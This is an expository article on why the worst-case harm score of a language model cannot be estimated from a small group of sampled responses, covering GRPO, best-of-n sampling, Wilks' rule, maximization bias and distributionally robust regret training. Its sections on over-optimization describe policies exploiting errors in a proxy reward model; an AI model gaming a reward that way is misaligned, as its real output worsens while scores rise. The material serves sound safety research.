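# Estimating the worst case from a small sample of language model responses

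## Why training objectives contain worst cases, and what a group of samples shows of them

Language models write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and they normally pick each token at random according to a set of probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to a great many responses (complete texts). After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to make good responses more likely. Most of the objectives they use are averages over responses, but some also contain a worst-case term, which is the largest value that a score takes over every response the model could give.

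Suppose a trainer has one prompt, a question about getting a wine stain out of a carpet, and a program that scores any answer for the harm it would do if someone followed it. The training objective contains the highest harm score over all possible answers, but the trainer can sample only 16. Those 16 score between 0 and 3, so the trainer uses 3 as the maximum. But one possible answer, which was not among the 16, recommends mixing two cleaning products that together give off poisonous gas, and the program would have scored it 40. The trainer could not have learned from the 16 scores that such an answer existed.

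A policy, written $\pi$, is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The trainer's 16 answers are draws from the policy, so they show which answers it tends to produce. But if the highest-scoring possible answer scores 40, the maximum is 40, however rarely the policy would produce that answer.

### Proxy rewards and over-optimization

Training objectives include worst-case terms largely because the scores are unreliable. The usual scorer is a reward model, a second network that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of responses. Its output is called the proxy reward because it stands in for what people would prefer. To check the result, researchers use a separate, usually stronger scorer that played no part in training the policy, and call its output the gold reward.

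Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimizing strongly against a proxy reward. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. As they optimized policies against a proxy, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing, a pattern called over-optimization. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, the gold reward followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The researchers chose this formula using data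 up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

More preference data allows only slightly more useful optimization against the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Their theorem bounds the gain from above but does not by itself predict the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw.

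The pattern also appears with a small current model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against a proxy that agreed with their gold model on 85.7% of response pairs. Under a standard training method, the gold reward peaked at 1.27 above its starting value, by which point the proxy reward had risen by 2.80. The proxy reward kept rising after that peak, which is better evidence of exaggeration than the difference between the two gains, because the two models score on different scales.

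Training moves probability toward responses with high proxy rewards, but some of those rewards are high only because the proxy is wrong. One remedy is to train against an imagined adversary that changes the proxy's scores in the most damaging way a fixed budget allows. Wang and colleagues' method, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), does this. Because its adversary can change the score of any response, the objective contains a maximum over all responses.

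### How GRPO uses a group

The 16 samples come from the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that needs an extra network to estimate how well the policy ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with others to the same prompt. One training step goes as follows:

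1. Freeze a copy of the current policy and draw a group of $G$ responses to the prompt from it.
2. Score every response with the reward model.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
5. Change the model's parameters so that responses with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

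If a group of four responses has scores 1, 2, 2 and 5, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Adding 100 to all four scores would not change the advantages, because GRPO uses only the differences within the group. Responses outside the group do not affect the calculation.

When every response in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, used GRPO on problems where an answer is simply right or wrong, and this happened on more than 35% of prompts. It is also one reason to draw many responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than related methods, because the advantage depends entirely on the comparison with peers. The groups are still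 small, however. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use 16 responses, while Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, use 6 in one run and 36 in another.

Step 5 usually consists of several small updates, and after the first, the policy is no longer the one that produced the samples. GRPO corrects for this with importance weights, as *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains. An importance weight is the probability of a sample under the distribution of interest, divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Suppose there are only two responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. The old policy gave each a probability of 0.5, and the new one gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B. With these weights, samples from the old policy average 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0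 = 0.8, which is the new policy's average reward. GRPO also limits the effect of the weights. With Wang and colleagues' settings, if a response has a positive advantage, raising its weight above 1.2 doesn't increase the objective any further.

KL divergence compares two policies by averaging ln(p/q) over responses drawn from the first policy, where p and q are a response's probabilities under the first and second policies. For the same two policies as above, the divergence from the new policy to the old one is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). In the other direction it is about 0.22 nats, so the order matters.

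Divergences in real training are much larger, because they add up over the tokens of a response. Wang and colleagues' GRPO runs reached their best gold reward about 39 nats from the starting policy. At that point, a response sampled from the trained policy was, on a geometric average, about $e^{39}$ times as likely under that policy as under the starting one. Even a very large sample from the starting policy would have had almost no chance of including the particular texts that the trained policy later produced.

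### How many responses there are

Wang and colleagues' policy is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and they cap responses at 128 tokens. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the vocabulary as 151,643 regular tokens and 22 control tokens. (The model's internal table of tokens has more rows than that. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), on the previous generation, puts this down to the needs of distributed training.) With roughly 152,000 choices at each of 128 positions, the number of possible strings is

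$$152{,}000^{128} \approx e^{1527} \approx 10^{663}.$$

Nearly all of these are gibberish, and the policy gives them almost no probability. The probability of an ordinary response is a better guide to what sampling can reach. Suppose the policy's uncertainty is 0.5 nats per token, though the true figure depends on the model and the prompt. The tokens it writes then have a geometric mean probability of about 0.61, and a given 128-token response has a probability of about $e^{-64}$, or $1.6 \times 10^{-28}$. A group of 16 contains that response with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-27}$. To have an even chance of drawing it once, the trainer would need about $4 \times 10^{27}$ samples, which would take about 140 trillion years at a million per second. Halving the assumed uncertainty raises the response's probability to about one in 80 trillion, which is still far too low for a group of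 16 to have a realistic chance of containing it.

At each position, Wang and colleagues' sampler keeps only the most probable tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability. A string that contains any other token can never appear in a group, however large, but it still counts in a maximum over all strings.

### Three meanings of "the worst case"

The phrase "worst case" can refer to at least three different quantities, and much confusion comes from estimating one and reporting it as another.

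The true maximum is the highest harm score over all strings. The policy's probabilities play no part in it.

A team about to release a model may care more about the worst response likely to occur in a given number of uses, such as a million. An exact measure of this is the lowest score that a single response has at most a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding. This score depends on the policy and grows with the number of uses.

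One can also average over the worst fraction of responses, such as the most harmful 1%. This average is usually called conditional value at risk (CVaR). It measures how bad those responses are as a group, rather than depending on just one.

The three can differ widely. In an invented example, 99% of a policy's responses score 0 and almost all of the remaining 1% score 10. One response in 100,000 scores 50, and a single string with probability $e^{-64}$ scores 1,000. The true maximum is therefore 1,000. The worst response to expect scores 50 in a million uses and 10 in a thousand. The average over the worst 1% is 10.04. The trainer with 16 samples gets only zeros about 85% of the time.

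### Why an average is within reach and the maximum is not

If $G$ scores are independent and lie between 0 and some upper limit $U$, their average differs from the true average by more than $t$ with a probability of at most $2\exp(-2Gt^2/U^2)$. This is Hoeffding's inequality, which Wang and colleagues use in their own proofs. With 16 samples, the error stays below $0.34\,U$ at least 95% of the time. With 1,600, it stays below $0.034\,U$. An error of up to a third of the range is large, but the trainer knows the limit, and it doesn't depend on the number of possible responses.

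Errors in averages also tend to cancel across prompts. Wang and colleagues use 16 prompts per update and 300 updates, or about 77,000 responses in one run, and averages that are too high for some prompts offset averages that are too low for others. But the largest score in a group can never be higher than the true maximum, so its errors are all in the same direction and pooling prompts does not remove them.

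No other formula applied to the same 16 scores avoids this problem. Suppose two harm scorers agree on every string except one, which has probability $e^{-64}$. The first scorer gives that string 0 and the second gives it $U$, while no other string scores above $0.1\,U$. The true maximum is then at most $0.1\,U$ under the first scorer and $U$ under the second. A group of 16 samples gets identical scores from both, except with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-27}$. When the scores are identical, any rule that turns them into an estimate gives the same answer for both scorers, so it is wrong by at least $0.45\,U$ for at least one of them. The true average differs between the scorers by only $U e^{-64}$, and the average over the worst 1% differs by at most a hundred times that, which is still negligible.

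The argument applies to a trainer who knows only the scores of the sampled responses. A trainer has more information if they can justify an assumption about how quickly high scores become rare, or if they can deliberately produce bad responses.

Sampling can provide evidence about the worst case in its other two senses, though 16 responses provide only a little. Directly observing the worst response in a million uses takes roughly a million samples. A group of 16 contains, on average, 0.16 responses from the worst 1% and four from the worst quarter.

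## What the largest value in a small sample estimates

The trainer with the carpet question used the largest of 16 harm scores, which was 3, to estimate a maximum that was really 40. The 3 was a poor estimate of that maximum, but the sampled maximum (the largest score in one group) does mark a level that only a small share of the policy's responses exceed. The size of that share depends on the number of draws and on luck. Nobody can work out from the group how far the remaining scores rise above that level.

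### How often a group misses a rare kind of response

Suppose a fraction $p$ of a policy's responses contain some piece of dangerous advice. One sampled response avoids it with probability $1-p$. The trainer draws the responses independently from a frozen copy of the policy, so the chance that all $G$ of them avoid it is

$$(1-p)^G.$$

| Share of responses with the advice | Chance that 8 draws miss it | Chance that 16 miss it | Chance that 100 miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
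|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 18.5% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 29,956 |

Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 gives the last column, $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$, which is close to $3/p$ when $p$ is small. A 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 event at least once therefore requires about 30,000 draws. Trainers rarely choose a group size this way. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that they usually settle on 8 or 16 by convention.

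The $p$ in the formula is the total probability of all responses that score about as badly as the advice to mix two cleaning products, however they are worded. Any one text of ordinary length has almost no chance of appearing in a group of 16, but a vast number of texts could give that advice, and together they might make up 1% of responses.

A group with no dangerous answers still gives an upper bound on $p$, though a high one. *SignalCount* (2026), which estimates how many records in a database fit a description, sets the bound at the rate that would give a sample of $n$ records a 10% chance of containing no matches, $1 - 0.10^{1/n}$. For a sample of 1,000, the bound is 0.23%, or 115 patients in a set of 50,000. For 16 responses, it is 13%.

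Missed responses matter even when the training objective is a plain average. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, studied problems where each answer is right or wrong and some right answers are rare. Let $\mu$ be the probability of any right answer and $\tau$ the probability of a rare right one. A group of $N$ changes the policy while missing the rare ones with probability

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

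The first term is the chance of missing them. The other two terms remove the groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because those give GRPO no training signal. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the result is 49% for groups of 2, peaks at 92% for groups of 7, and is 85% for groups of 16. It falls to 5% only for groups of around 300.

Each such update makes the sampled right answers more likely, and because probabilities must sum to one, it can take probability from right answers outside the sample. Plyusov and colleagues saw signs of this on a mathematics test. Training with groups of 8 gave better results on a single attempt than training with groups of 2, but worse results when the model had 256 attempts at each problem. This fits the formula, although a benchmark score doesn't directly show which answers lost probability.

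### The 59-sample rule

The 95th percentile is the score that 5% of responses exceed. Drawing at least one response above it is therefore an event with $p = 5\%$, and a sample of $N$ achieves this with probability $1 - 0.95^N$. Asking for at least 95% gives

$$0.95^N \le 0.05, \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

so 59 draws are enough. The same calculation gives 29 draws for the 90th percentile and 299 for the 99th, figures that also appear in *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019), where the quantity of interest is the hydrogen that drums of waste give off. The method goes back to a 1941 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Nuclear engineers use it to check reactor designs. They run a simulation 59 times with randomly varied inputs and treat the worst result as a limit.

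In control engineering, two groups of researchers independently showed that, for a system with uncertain parameters, $N \ge \ln(1/\delta)/\ln(1/(1-\varepsilon))$ draws are enough to be $1-\delta$ confident that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases exceed the sampled maximum. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, proved that this holds even when the values are discrete. That matters for language models because many scorers give only whole numbers or a pass or fail. For such scorers, the guarantee applies to the fraction of responses that score strictly above the sampled maximum.

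A group of 16 is well short of the 59 responses needed for 95% confidence that the largest score exceeds the 95th percentile. With 16, the largest score exceeds that percentile only 56% of the time, and the trainer can be 95% confident only that it exceeds the 83rd percentile.

If no two scores tie, an average of $1/(G+1)$ of the policy's responses score above the largest in a group of $G$. For a group of 16, this is 1/17, or about 5.9%, because a 17th response would be as likely as any of the first 16 to be the highest, and so would have a 1/17 chance of scoring above all of them. The share varies a lot between groups, and in nine out of ten groups of 16 it lies between 0.3% and 17%.

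### Why the rule never bounds the maximum

With 59 draws, the trainer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of responses score above the largest one seen. This guarantee doesn't limit how high those responses score, and it would still hold if they all went from 4 to 4,000. More draws lower this 5% limit, to 1% with 299 draws and 0.1% with 2,995, but no finite number brings it to zero.

The largest error in a random sample can be well below what a targeted search finds. In *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) simulated 120 neural networks that do part of their computing with light. Each device had 32 alignment and manufacturing settings that could vary within fixed tolerances. For each network, they compared the worst of 1,000 random devices with a device that optimization algorithms had found by searching for high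 error. In all 120 cases the searched device had the larger error, between 1.06 and 2.71 times the largest random one. For four of the networks they also tested 100,000 random devices, and the largest error among those was only 47% to 68% of the searched device's error.

For each network, Roy and colleagues could say from the random tests, with 95% confidence, that a random device had at most a 0.37% chance of being as bad as the one found by search. They could not have deduced the size of that device's error from this. Even the error found by search is only a lower bound on the worst case, since a better search might find a larger one. Their space was also far easier to search than the set of all texts, because it had 32 dimensions and they could follow gradients through a simulator.

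The sampled maximum also varies widely from one sample to the next. In *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, Pál and Makai (2013) drew 1,000 samples of 59 values each from a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal). The distribution's 95th percentile is about 27.7, and roughly 940 of the 1,000 maxima exceeded it, close to the 952 that theory predicts. But the maxima ranged from 22 to 132. An analyst who drew only one sample might report either figure, and both would be correct applications of the rule.

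The largest value in a small sample is also not a good estimate of the percentile it is meant to cover. For a standard normal distribution the 95th percentile is 1.645, but Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that the 59-draw method gives 2.313, which is 41% too high. The method overshoots because it is designed to reach or exceed the percentile with 95% confidence. Its result can be far above the percentile and still be far below the true maximum.

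### How fast the sampled maximum grows

How much a larger sample helps depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly high scores become rare. The table gives the average sampled maximum for three invented scorers. The first scorer's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second's follow a normal distribution and are measured in standard deviations above the mean. The third's have a heavy tail, where a response scores above $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for any $x$ of at least 1.

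| Draws | Even spread, 0 to 1 | Normal | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.77 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2.51 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.24 | 56.1 |

In the first row, an average of 1/17 of responses score above the sampled maximum under all three scorers. Under the even spread, those responses can score only slightly higher, because the true maximum is 1 and the sampled maximum is already 0.94. Under the normal distribution, going from 16 draws to 1,000 raises the maximum by only about 1.5 standard deviations. The maximum never stops rising, but it rises so slowly that a trainer might think it had nearly stopped. Under the heavy tail, every tenfold increase in draws roughly triples the maximum.

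Real scorers work on a finite set of strings, so a true maximum always exists, and the last two columns can only describe the range of scores that sampling reaches. A scorer with a known upper limit doesn't necessarily belong in the first column. The maximum of the even spread is easy to estimate because a tenth of the responses score in the top tenth of the range. If a harm scorer has an upper limit of 40 but only one response in a million scores above 3, a group of 16 will almost always have a maximum of 3 or less.

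A trainer with 100 responses can estimate the average maximum of a sample of 16. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compares three formulas for doing this. Estimating the average maximum of a sample larger than 100 requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution, usually from extreme value theory.

### How much of the policy a group leaves unseen

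A sample can show how much it has missed in one limited sense. It can be used to estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next draw will be something that has not appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of draws whose result appeared exactly once. If ten draws give A three times, B and C twice each, and D, E and F once each, the estimate is 3/10.

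A response of probability $q$ appears exactly once in $n$ draws with probability $nq(1-q)^{n-1}$, so it adds $q(1-q)^{n-1}$ to the expected share of draws that occurred once. It adds $q(1-q)^n$ to the expected missing mass, which is the probability that it is absent from all $n$ draws and then appears on the next one. The two amounts differ only by a factor of $1-q$, which is close to 1 for rare responses, and this is why the estimate works. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) finds that the estimate is close to the true value on two artificial distributions over 100 items. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews a guarantee that, in general, the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

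When all 16 responses in a group differ, which is normal unless they are very short, each has occurred once, and the estimated share of the policy's probability on unseen responses is 100%. This is almost exactly right, because the 16 responses together account for a negligible share of that probability.

The figure becomes more useful if the trainer counts answers with the same meaning as the same item. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) sorts model outputs by their wording and warns that counting paraphrases separately inflates the estimate. Suppose the trainer sorts the 16 carpet answers by cleaning method and finds seven that use soap, four that use vinegar, three that use baking soda, and two that each use a method no other answer uses. The estimate is now 2/16, or about a 12.5% chance that the next answer suggests a new method. It doesn't indicate how that method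 would score. The new method could be soda water or the mixture that gives off poisonous gas. A soap answer could also contain a dangerous extra step that none of the first seven had.

The trainer can also put an upper bound on the probability of any single unseen response. At most $1/q$ responses can have a probability of $q$ or more, and each of them is absent from 16 draws with probability at most $(1-q)^{16}$. So, with 95% confidence, no unseen response has a probability above about 24%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) proves tighter bounds for a related sampling model, but its main theorem assumes that the logarithm of the number of possible items is small compared with the sample size. That assumption fails here, because the logarithm of $10^{663}$ possible strings is about 1,527 and the group has 16 responses.

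### Why a safe upper limit is no easier

No rule can estimate the maximum reliably from 16 scores, because raising the score of one unseen response can change the true maximum without changing the data. A trainer might settle for an upper limit that is at least as high as the true maximum in 95% of groups, whatever the scorer.

That request can't be met either. Suppose a harmless scorer gives no response a score above 3, and a second scorer differs only in giving one very rare response a score of $U$, the top of the scale. The true maximum under the second scorer is $U$, so the rule has to return at least $U$ in 95% of groups. But nearly every group lacks the rare response and so has the same scores under both scorers. The rule must therefore return $U$ about 95% of the time for the harmless scorer as well. A limit that is valid for every scorer is nearly always the top of the scale, which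 the trainer knew before drawing any responses.

The argument holds even if the altered responses aren't extremely rare. If they make up 1% of the policy's output, 85% of groups of 16 contain none of them. The rule then has to return $U$ for the harmless scorer in at least 80% of groups.

A diagnostic check on a sample usually misses whatever the sample missed. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) describes a test for whether a sampler has overlooked whole regions of a distribution. The test looks for the regions by running a search from many starting points. If each run reaches a region with probability $\alpha$, then $R$ runs all miss it with probability $(1-\alpha)^R$, and in that case the region is missing from both the estimate and the check. Agreement between two samples is therefore evidence only about the regions both can reach. In an experiment with eight regions and 32 runs,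 the search found the same four regions twice, so the check showed perfect agreement even though the estimate was off by 0.29. With 1,024 runs the check was reliable, because the search was then likely to find even the hardest region.

### When a small group is enough

All of this depends on high-scoring responses being rare, and often they are not. The trainer doesn't need the highest-scoring response, only one that scores close to it. If 20% of a policy's responses score within 0.1 of the true maximum, a group of 16 has a 97% chance of containing at least one of them, regardless of how many strings are possible, and the sampled maximum is then at most 0.1 too low.

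If a sampled score reaches a known upper limit, the trainer knows it is the maximum. The clearest case is a right-or-wrong problem, where the highest possible score is 1 and one correct answer in the group proves that the maximum is 1. Without a known limit, the trainer has to assume that near-maximal responses are common, because a group in which every score is close to 3 looks the same whether the true maximum is 3.1 or 40.

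Control engineers defend sampling on different grounds. Chen and Zhou note that computing an exact worst case is often intractable and that designing for it can make a system needlessly cautious, so they accept a small chance of exceeding the limit. This is reasonable when a rare failure is tolerable, but it replaces the maximum with a quantile, which must be chosen to suit the use. If 5% of responses exceed a limit, a model that answers a million prompts will exceed it about 50,000 times.

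This defence does not apply to an objective that contains the maximum, as DRRO's does. Wang and colleagues themselves call the largest value in a group "not faithful to the target in general".

### Noisy scores push the estimate up

So far we have assumed that each response has one fixed score, so the sampled maximum could only be too low. But some scores contain random error. A human rater, or a judge model that samples its verdict, may give the same response a 4 one time and a 6 another. The highest score in a group then tends to belong to a response whose score was raised by random error.

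Suppose response A deserves a score of 5 and response B deserves a 4, and the scorer is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability each time. There are four equally likely outcomes.

| A's score | B's score | Winning score | Winner's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 (A) |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 (B) |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 (A) |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 (A) |

The winning score averages 5.25, although the better response deserves only 5. This excess is called maximization bias. If both responses deserved 5, the average would be 5.5, and if B deserved only 3, it would be 5. The bias is largest when the responses deserve nearly equal scores, because the noise then determines which one wins.

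*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure how much a winning score overestimates. Here, the winning score is on average 0.25 higher than the best true score, which is 5, and 0.5 higher than the true score of whichever response won, which averages 4.75. The second excess is the winner's curse in its usual sense, since someone who deploys the winner and expects it to match its score will be disappointed on average. It is larger than the first by the average loss from sometimes picking the wrong response, here 0.25, and the paper proves that this relation always holds.

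For $M$ candidates whose scores are independent and correct on average, there is a general ceiling on the bias relative to the best candidate. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, give it as

$$0 \le \text{bias} \le \sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the error in candidate $i$'s score. In the two-response example the ceiling is 1, and the bias is at most 0.5. For 16 candidates with the same error $\sigma$, the ceiling is $3.87\sigma$. If the errors are normal and the candidates equally good, the actual bias is $1.77\sigma$, the figure from the earlier table, because everything the winner has over the average is then luck.

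The standard correction is to score each response twice, choose the winner with the first scores and report its second score. Luck in the first scores doesn't inflate the second, which averages 4.75 in the example. That is too low, because B sometimes wins. Peer, Tessler and colleagues (2021) proved in *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* that with two candidates, normal errors and more than ten scores for each, the smallest mean squared error comes from using fewer than half of the scores to choose the winner and the rest to estimate its value. The choice hardly matters if the candidates are almost equal, and it takes only a few scores if they are far apart.

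In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that splitting the data this way reduced bias best when the candidates were similar, while the uncorrected maximum did best when they were far apart. Waltz and Okhrin cite proofs, the earliest from 1968, that for various distributions no unbiased estimate of the largest mean exists.

A reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time, so the sampled maximum does not overestimate that model's own highest score. It does tend to overestimate the gold reward, for which the model's score is a proxy. The proxy's error is fixed for each response but varies between responses, and the top response is selected partly because its error raises its score. Best-of-$n$ sampling against a proxy is this kind of selection on a large scale.

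### Which error is larger

The error in a noisy sampled maximum is the sum of two gaps:

$$\underbrace{(\text{winning score} - \text{best true score in the group})}_{\text{noise, positive on average}} + \underbrace{(\text{best true score in the group} - \text{true maximum})}_{\text{omission, never positive}}.$$

In the carpet example, the omission gap is $3 - 40 = -37$. If the harm scorer also had random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the noise gap would average at most 3.87, so omission would still cause most of the error. If 16 answers are equally good and the question has no much better or worse answer, the omission gap is close to zero and noise causes nearly all of the error. In general, omission causes most of the error when the scorer is consistent and extreme responses are rare, while noise does when near-maximal responses are common and differ by less than the scorer's typical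 error.

Drawing more responses narrows the omission gap but tends to widen the noise gap. For equally good candidates, the noise gap grows from $1.77\sigma$ with 16 candidates to $2.51\sigma$ with 100. A larger group can therefore turn an estimate that was too low into one that is too high. Averaging several scores for each response reduces $\sigma$ but doesn't change the omission gap.

Both errors can be large at once. Suppose true scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the responses that sampling reaches, the scorer's errors have the same spread, and one response far too rare to sample has a true score of 6. The highest reported score in a sample of 16 then averages 2.5. Half of that comes from scorer error, so the true score of the top-scoring response averages only 1.25, and the reported maximum is on average 3.5 below the true one.

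## A reward-training method whose exact objective needs a hidden maximum

DRRO's objective contains the true maximum, so a sampled maximum that is too low puts an error into every update. The exact objective is simple enough to work out what a trainer should do, and how far a trainer who sees only a group of sampled responses departs from it.

Minimizing worst-case regret predates its use on language models. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, studied it as an alternative to ordinary worst-case optimization, which can be overly cautious. Regret problems are often hard to solve, and some classical ones are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. Wang and colleagues found that the problem becomes much easier when only the rewards are uncertain.

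### Regret under a wrong reward model

Take one prompt and number all its possible responses from 1 to $n$. Response $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ and proxy reward $r_i$. DRRO assumes that its true reward is $r_i + \Delta_i$. Nobody knows the errors $\Delta_i$, but their total size is limited:

$$|\Delta_1| + |\Delta_2| + \dots + |\Delta_n| \le \delta.$$

The budget $\delta$ covers the whole prompt, so the adversary can spread it over many responses or spend it all on one. (Wang and colleagues start from a more general problem, where people differ in how they value a response and the adversary chooses a distribution over reward functions. Only the mean of that distribution affects a policy's average reward, so the general problem reduces to this one.)

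A policy's regret is the gap between its average true reward and that of the best possible policy, with both averages using the same true rewards. The trainer has to commit to a policy $\pi$ before learning the errors. The adversary then picks the errors that make the regret largest, and the trainer wants the policy that keeps this largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Delta}\ \Big[\max_{\beta} \sum_i \beta_i (r_i + \Delta_i) - \sum_i \pi_i (r_i + \Delta_i)\Big].$$

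Here $\beta$ is the policy the trainer would have chosen with hindsight. If the trainer could set the probabilities for each prompt separately, they could solve the whole problem one prompt at a time. But a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so the solution for one prompt is only a guide.

Suppose a prompt has just five possible responses, and $\delta = 1$.

| Response | Probability $\pi_i$ | Proxy reward $r_i$ | $r_i - \delta\pi_i$ |
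|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.04 | 2.0 | 1.96 |
| E | 0.01 | 3.0 | 2.99 |

The policy's average proxy reward is 1.09. If the proxy is exactly right, the best policy always answers E, and the regret is 3 − 1.09 = 1.91. The adversary could subtract 1 from A's reward, which would lower the policy's average by 0.5 and raise the regret to 2.41. Adding 1 to E's reward would raise the regret further, to 2.90, because the best policy would gain 1 while the current policy, which answers E only 1% of the time, would gain 0.01.

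### How the adversary spends the budget

This choice is the worst possible one, and the same reasoning works for any policy. The best hindsight policy can always be one that gives a single response every time, so consider the regret against response $i$:

$$r_i - \sum_j \pi_j r_j + (1-\pi_i)\Delta_i - \sum_{j \ne i} \pi_j \Delta_j.$$

Each unit of budget that the adversary adds to response $i$ raises this by $1-\pi_i$. Each unit it takes from another response $j$ raises it by $\pi_j$, which is never more than $1-\pi_i$ because probabilities sum to one. The adversary therefore loses nothing by putting the whole budget on response $i$. Choosing the most damaging $i$ gives the worst-case regret:

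$$\delta + \max_i\,(r_i - \delta\pi_i) - \sum_j \pi_j r_j.$$

For the example this is 1 + 2.99 − 1.09 = 2.90, as before.

Wang and colleagues call $r_i - \delta\pi_i$ the uncovered reward of response $i$. It is high when the proxy rates a response highly and the policy rarely produces it. The trainer knows $\delta$ and can estimate the average reward from a group, but finding the largest uncovered reward requires comparing all $n$ responses.

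### The policy with the smallest worst-case regret

If the trainer could see all the responses, the best policy would follow a rule that Wang and colleagues compare to filling a vessel with water. For a chosen level $t$, every response other than the top-rated one gets probability $(r_i - t)/\delta$ if its reward is above $t$, and zero otherwise. The top-rated response gets the remaining probability.

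Lowering $t$ reduces the largest uncovered reward, but it moves probability from the top response to worse ones. The trainer should stop lowering $t$ when the loss of average reward outweighs the reduction, or when the top response has no probability left to move. With $\delta = 1$ in the example, the best policy always answers E. Its worst-case regret is zero, since errors totalling 1 cannot put D above E. With $\delta = 2$, the best policy answers E 75% of the time and D 25%. With $\delta = 4$, it answers E 70% of the time, D 25% and B 5%.

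As the budget grows further, the policy approaches an even spread over all responses. Wang and colleagues state a condition under which every response here would get a share once $\delta$ reaches 4, but their own theorem implies that this happens only at $\delta = 7$. At $\delta = 5$, for instance, giving C a share would raise the worst-case regret from 3.26 to 3.34.

### Protecting the reward itself

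Ordinary distributionally robust optimization (DRO) protects the policy's average reward instead of its regret. The adversary now does most damage by taking the whole budget from the policy's most probable response, so the trainer maximizes

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i.$$

The penalty does not depend on which responses the proxy rates highest. DRO's best policy splits the probability equally among some number of top-rated responses. The two methods compare as follows when $\delta = 2$.

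| Policy | Average proxy reward | Worst average reward | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always E | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DRRO: 75% E, 25% D | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| DRO: 50% E, 50% D | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

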